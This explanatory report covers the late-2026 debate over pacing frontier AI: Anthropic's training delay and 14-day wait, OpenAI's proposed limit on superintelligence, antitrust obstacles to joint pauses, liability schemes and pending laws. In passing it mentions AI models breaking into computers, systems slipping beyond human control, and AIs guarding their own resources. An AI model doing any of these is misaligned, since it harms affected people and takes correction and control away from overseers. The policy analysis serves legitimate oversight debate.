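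Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei also explained that pacing would mean taking enough time to align each model (make it behave as people intend) and to let outsiders confirm that it was aligned. It would not mean halting training or technical progress.

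His rivals quickly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

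The four men agreed on a principle, but only Amodei had made a commitment that morning, though Altman soon matched it by promising to let in evaluators too. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just another attempt to capture regulators or influence the midterm elections. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

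### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Google's releases show no sign of a slowdown. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a source that is partisan about Anthropic. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems were starting to do the work of building better AI systems. Google could still have slowed its training, because a model released in November began training much earlier. It also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, 9to5Google reported in September.

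Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, but pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Musk's endorsement didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything.

Berkowitz found nobody in China reconsidering in a similar way. Later that month the Chinese company Xiaomi released a family of open-weight models after expanding its use of reinforcement learning, TechNode reported, which suggests it was not slowing down. The developers known to have stopped something in 2026 were therefore mainly the two that had disclosed the most about their own accidents. Those two may have been the most careful or had the most to fix, or the others may have told the public less.

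### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic first disclosed its autumn delay to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and all that someone needs to copy to have the model.

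Anthropic's IPO filing devoted about 94 pages to risks, including the possibility that pauses in training would delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole document as close to the opposite of a plan for restraint. In his view, Anthropic was telling investors that it would not slow down alone, that its core business plan was to have its models improve their successors, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed.

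METR's evaluators, who had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, estimated in a 5 November report that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The public can't fully assess this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

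The shares began trading on 19 November, after a record sale that raised about $81 billion. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

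On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

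Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This work takes up scarce engineers' time, which makes it harder to dismiss as a gesture than setting a date.

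Amodei conceded in a note to the essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Customers hadn't lost much, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

If the delayed model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $930 million in sales at a run rate of $81 billion. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could afford that loss. Permanently losing customers to a rival that released a better model in those six weeks would hurt far more, but nobody can yet estimate how much.

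### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step, and he wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

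The wait sets research back by less than 14 days because researchers keep using the old model in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes them 10% faster than the old one did. Without the wait, they would have finished 14 days of work in about 12.7 days, so they lose about 1.3 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose seven days. When a model multiplies the speed of research by g, a 14-day wait delays research by 14 × (1 − 1/g) days. The rule therefore causes very little delay when a new model is only modestly better, and the most when it would suddenly accelerate research, which is when people would most want time to study it.

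Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how little Anthropic offers, which is a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude. He generously assumes that research stops completely during each wait and that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. The waits would then delay disaster by 84 days. If the old model instead kept working during the waits, the total delay would be about 8 days with each generation 10% faster than the last, or 42 days with each twice as fast. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and he now changes the 50 to 85.

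Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, views the wait more favourably than the delay in pretraining. Using his group's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the larger estimates depend on the wait applying to every small improvement in a model.

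The six-week delay in pretraining, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and discoveries made in December can go into the run that starts in January.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is talking about a commercial race and Lifland about when the danger arrives. A company can fall more than a month behind its competitors while delaying the danger by only about two days. The time might matter more if Anthropic uses it to make its weights hard to steal, since that would protect later models too.

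### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay a few hours after Amodei's second. They would limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, though the limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. They think a limit is necessary because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models improve.

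Such a limit requires a way to measure how smart a model is. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

1. Give the model a text it hasn't seen, and at each point note the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next.
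2. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities. If they were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4.
3. Divide 1 by that mean. Here the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing between four equally likely words each time.

Lower perplexity is better, and it tends to fall steadily as developers use more computing power and data. The measure is also hard to game if the test text stays secret. But it is a strange basis for comparing machines with people, since even early language models predicted the next word better than most people can. It could also miss the abilities that matter most in an agent. For example, reinforcement learning on long tasks can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

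Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's essay sets no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is true of the text as it stands. OpenAI did commit to publishing its progress on perplexity over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It also complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Publishing its own figures gives rivals some of the information that OpenAI says it lacks about them, and a developer that wanted only to race would have little reason to do so.

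OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. A developer gives up nothing by making this promise today, but it would have to give up a great deal to keep it if it had built a superintelligence and wasn't sure whether it could control it.

### Caution, repair or good business

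Most of the pauses in the table followed an accident and look like repairs, which don't necessarily show that a developer is more cautious than its competitors. The decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence of caution, because the model worked and people wanted to buy it.

The November delay is harder to classify. Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong, but it paused to reach a security standard it didn't yet meet, so it was also fixing an existing weakness. It told investors that the reason was the risk of theft. A thief who copied the weights could misuse the model, but would also take Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company interested only in profit might well have waited six weeks to improve its security. The alignment work is less obviously self-serving, though after a year of break-ins and lawsuits, there is also commercial value in a model that doesn't break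 into other people's computers.

Tech Trenches uses dates to argue that Anthropic's warnings were self-interested. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark helped write a warning about self-improving AI three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. The first pacing essay came ten days before a new product, and the second came eleven days after the shares began trading. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk in October, then presented it as leadership on safety in November. But in 2026 the company was releasing a product or raising money almost every month, so a warning published on a random date would often have been close to one of these events. Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

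The share price seems to support the suspicion that caution is profitable. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, and they briefly fell below that on 24 November. On 30 November, the day of the essay, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that they fell about 2% in early trading the next day.

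But investors had known about the delay since 26 October. On 30 November, the index company MSCI also added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy. The same day, there were reports that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption, and rumours that its November revenue had beaten expectations. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. The price suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster, though even that is uncertain, because the other news could have hidden a small loss.

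Customers hadn't visibly reacted to the delay by early December. GF Securities expected Anthropic's run rate to reach about $89 billion that month, roughly 10% more than at the end of October. That figure is an estimate, and even an accurate one would be a poor test of customers' reaction, because the delayed model wasn't yet due on the market. Customers will have a reason to leave only if a rival's next model is clearly better and Anthropic has nothing to match it.

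Amodei openly says that restraint can benefit a company, and his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on it. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He objects more strongly that a company has to stay near the front to raise other companies' standards, which makes everyone go faster, and that the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still "woefully inadequate".

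So the same act can be both sincere and profitable, but outsiders can hardly tell when a pause is neither. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The prospectus is some reassurance, because a company that lies to investors risks prosecution.

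The 14-day wait has no such backing. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei didn't promise to let anyone check the wait or publish a record of it. The embedded evaluators could do this if they had full access. But Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them quite as much access as an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

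### Whether to stop alone

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop now and tell the world why. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Lifland wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks fail, he thinks the developers should resume work as slowly as they can without losing.

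Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same LessWrong post, defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would lower humanity's chances by stopping alone, because it would leave the work to a developer more likely to get it wrong.

But Anthropic may not win even if it keeps going. If it has an even chance of winning, the odds of a good outcome are 70%, halfway between 80% if it wins and 60% if it doesn't, so stopping alone would lower them by ten points instead of 20. Stopping might also persuade others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the odds to 95%. Stopping would then give better odds than continuing if the chance of it leading to a general slowdown were above 10/35, or about 29%. If Anthropic were certain to win the race, that chance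 would have to be above 20/35, or about 57%.

Dearnaley's figures are guesses and the 95% is invented, but people in this debate disagree about these same quantities. Someone who thinks Anthropic is hardly safer than its rivals will think little would be lost if it stopped, while Amodei, who thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small", presumably thinks a great deal would be. The reaction to his September essay gives some idea of how likely others would be to follow. His three main American rivals agreed with him within nine hours, but by the end of November only OpenAI had clearly stopped anything comparable, after an accident of its own.

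## Laws and agreements that would make restraint cheaper

A developer that stops alone loses money and may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Laws can reduce that loss by requiring rivals to stop too, and can make racing more expensive by making developers pay for the damage they cause. But American law also discourages companies from agreeing with each other to slow down, because they may be sued for acting as a cartel.

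### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few types outright, including agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons. If four oil companies agreed to pump less, they couldn't defend the agreement by proving that they were worried about the climate. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint AI pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

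Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, whose worst risks fall on people who have no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. If a six-month slowdown made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 50 million people, they would have lost $600 million. A court would triple that to $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies that agreed to the slowdown could owe the whole sum. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' fear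 of antitrust is a central reason they don't collaborate more on security.

The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it legally riskier. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers hear about the failure.
3. The others stop developing similar models.
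4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but no developer can count on the others to stop. A contract with inspections and penalties would solve that problem, but it would also give a plaintiff written proof of an agreement. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Antitrust law therefore discourages restraint in the cases where developers would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same.

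Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object only to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to any company doing so on its own. *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (The Legal 500, 2026) adds that they acknowledge AI may be dangerous. Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei's essay, which seem a weak basis for alleging a deal, especially as Google and SpaceXAI have not visibly slowed down. But defending even a weak case costs money, which may make executives more hesitant to endorse a rival's call for caution.

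### What the companies asked for and what officials answered

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety. He and Amodei could both be right, because talking about safety is legally very different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

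Antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He suspected them of wanting to keep out competitors, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Two prominent antitrust officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption.

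The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. In 2014 it and the FTC told companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement might reassure developers who want to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies could also promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed.

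Smaller competitors fear that a waiver would let the largest companies write the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rule-making by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Companies could easily use an agreement to delay dangerous models as cover for delaying cheap ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that a court would view companies more favorably if they researched safety together but set their own timetables, though separate timetables would sacrifice most of the purpose of a joint pause.

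Felstead prefers a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The law would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term. OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence relies instead on standards that companies agree on among themselves, with no specific role for the government, so it is more exposed to the antitrust problem than Amodei's proposal.

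### Making developers pay for harm

Full liability for harm to outsiders would lower the break-even point in the invoice example from $750 back to $375, so the company would keep its human reviewer in more cases. If victims could trace only one loss in ten to the right company, courts would have to award ten times the damage to have the same effect.

Better tracing of agents' actions would make such enormous awards unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people but run by AIs. Each action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp, so a victim would know whom to sue. The AIs would have a reason to obey the law, because paying damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to adopt this voluntarily. The idea also relies on AIs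 guarding their resources, which is one of the tendencies that make people nervous about agents.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers of systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company responsible. Milder rules would apply to systems that lack one of the three properties, such as a self-driving car, which isn't general, or a chatbot that only answers questions, which isn't autonomous.

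Suppose a developer can make a profit of $1.2 billion by selling an agent that works unattended, or $1 billion by selling one that asks before risky steps. The unattended agent has a 3% chance of doing $15 billion of damage, and the supervised one has a 1% chance. The table shows the developer's profit after subtracting average damages.

| Rule | Unattended agent | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
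| Victims recover a tenth of their losses | $1,155 million | $985 million |
| Strict liability for both | $750 million | $850 million |
| Strict liability for the unattended agent only | $750 million | $985 million |

The last row is closest to Aguirre's proposal, and it gives the developer the strongest reason to keep a person involved. It can also discourage an unattended agent that would be better for society. If the unattended agent earned $1.4 billion, it would be worth $950 million after all its damage, compared with $850 million for the supervised one. The developer would still choose the supervised agent, because under the milder rule it is worth $985 million to the company.

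A user can get around the distinction by putting a chatbot in a loop that carries out its suggestions. Joint liability might help, because it would give the chatbot's maker a reason to watch for such loops. But the maker of an open-weight model can't monitor its users. No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns, or deter a developer from risking a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce the rule. Aguirre also wanted hard caps on computing power.

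A law could require insurance, so that developers pay for risk every year rather than only after a disaster. If a model has a one-in-500 chance of doing $50 billion of damage in a year, a fair premium is $100 million, and a developer that halved the risk would save $50 million a year. The developer would get that saving only if the insurer could tell that the risk had halved. Some insurers already exclude AI from their coverage. American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents through a common pool, but the law caps what they owe, so the public bears any cost above the cap.

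### Amodei's five principles, step by step

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a law covering only frontier developers. He had already called in June for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). From the fuller account in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a new model would go through roughly these steps:

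1. Before training begins, the company assesses how the model might misbehave, how well staff can monitor it and how secure it is. The company repeats this before using the model internally, and it has to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a tester with a government licence, checks the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
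3. Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access verify that the company's precautions work as it claims.
4. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. If the model passes a capability threshold, it has to meet matching standards of safety and security. Otherwise the agency can stop its training or deployment.

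For example, the agency might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer of a model with that ability would have to secure its weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service, and the model would have to stay within its instructions in nearly all tests. If the model failed the tests, the developer would have to fix it before going further. Amodei gave no specific values and would leave them to the agency.

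Together, the five principles would reduce what a developer loses by being careful, because its American rivals would have to take the same precautions. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Amodei wrote that the waiting period "would function as a control rod", a reference to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period applies to the developer's own use of a model, where there may be no customer to object. But, like Anthropic's own 14-day wait, it would delay research by less than its full length. A 90-day wait would delay research by about eight days if the new model made researchers 10% faster, and by 45 days if it doubled their speed.

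A developer could make the wait less effective by improving its model in small steps. Ten improvements of 7% each almost double a model's speed, though no single one looks "significant". Even if the law closes that gap, Lifland considers a wait of 60 to 90 days only a good first step. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the proposal would still let companies get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

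The thresholds are more controversial. Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that nobody can reliably tell from a model's tests how dangerous it will become, so companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Their group, the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power that a company spends on AI research. Inspectors can check a cap more easily than they can judge a model's danger, because they can count chips. But a cap also slows harmless research, and regulators would have to lower it whenever researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because he thinks its judgment, even if disputed, would be better than leaving the decision to the companies.

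### Who would write the rules

Rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep its competitors out. If testing a frontier model cost $100 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its annual revenue on it, while a start-up might go bankrupt. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would have to start paying just as it began to threaten the leaders. Public funding for the tests would reduce the leaders' advantage, though taxpayers might reasonably object to paying.

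Large companies can also lobby for weak rules. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI praised Amodei's essay but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. In the essay, Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they follow every rule, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). As an easy test, Bullock proposed writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

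The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's June proposal, finding that it explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it explained the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework at least addressed companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator, by having evaluators rated and assigned to companies.

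No such law is close to passing. A Democratic Congress takes office in January, which improves the odds, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that President Trump can veto its bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

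### What governments have already done

The measures that already exist demand much less than Amodei's principles:

| Measure | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
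| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |

The EU's rule is the only one in the table that directly limits unattended operation. It covers uses such as hiring, lending and policing, so it usually wouldn't apply to a coding agent that works overnight. It requires that the people overseeing the system be aware of automation bias, but a bored reviewer who approves everything, or a firm that allows only ten seconds per decision, would still defeat its purpose. California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone has the same weakness, since a manager can sign whatever the machine recommends.

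The EU can fine a company that breaks its oversight rule up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $2.4 billion if the company takes in $81 billion a year. New York can fine the same company at most $3 million for a repeat offence, which is about 20 minutes of its revenue. The state laws therefore work mainly by making accidents public, which can drive away a developer's customers and give its victims evidence.

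Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. The accord may put some pressure on a company that ignores its auditor, but a company that expects to win the race would probably accept the embarrassment.

### What a delay costs

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Suppose AI would eventually save ten million lives a year, and a law postponed this by two months. The delay would lead to about 1.7 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose AI could also cause a disaster that killed all eight billion people alive. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than about one in 4,800. Whether it reduced the risk that much would depend on what developers did with the time. Someone who thinks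 the risk is negligible, or that two months would do nothing to reduce it, should oppose the law.

In the short run, customers might barely notice a delay, since most haven't used what existing models can do. Manu Kapur, who directs the Singapore-ETH Centre, told CNA in *'Trading chaos for reliability'* that slower progress at the frontier could speed up the productive use of AI by giving organisations time to adapt. That fits McKinsey's finding that more firms are scaling agents but no more of them are reporting profits. His argument is less convincing for medical research, where a better model might be useful immediately.

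### China and the length of the delay

A domestic law does nothing to slow developers abroad. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither side has promised to slow down. The incident channel could still help, because a frank report of an accident might persuade a doubtful government that the danger is real, and two governments that both fear a disaster have more reason to hold back.

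An agreement to stop would need each side to verify that the other had stopped. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but nobody can tell from outside what their chips are computing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying what companies do, an idea he borrowed from banks, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. China and the United States seem unlikely to let each other's evaluators into their most secret laboratories. A draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in 2025 would instead track AI chips and restrict the scale of training. If inspectors catch cheating only half the time, the penalty needs to be twice as large as if they always caught it. No court can fine a superpower, so the most likely penalty is that the other side starts racing again.

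Whether an American slowdown could be enough by itself depends mostly on how long it has to last. Lifland reads Amodei as believing it could be enough, though Amodei never quite says so. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so he wants a deal with China.

Amodei's estimates suggest that the United States has little room to slow down alone. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts American developers at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He would extend the lead by restricting chip exports and China's remote access to foreign data centres. New American rules on remote access have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. If these controls work, and if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models,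 the United States might be able to slow down for a year without losing its lead. A slowdown of several years would be much harder without China's agreement, and stricter export controls may make China less willing to agree.
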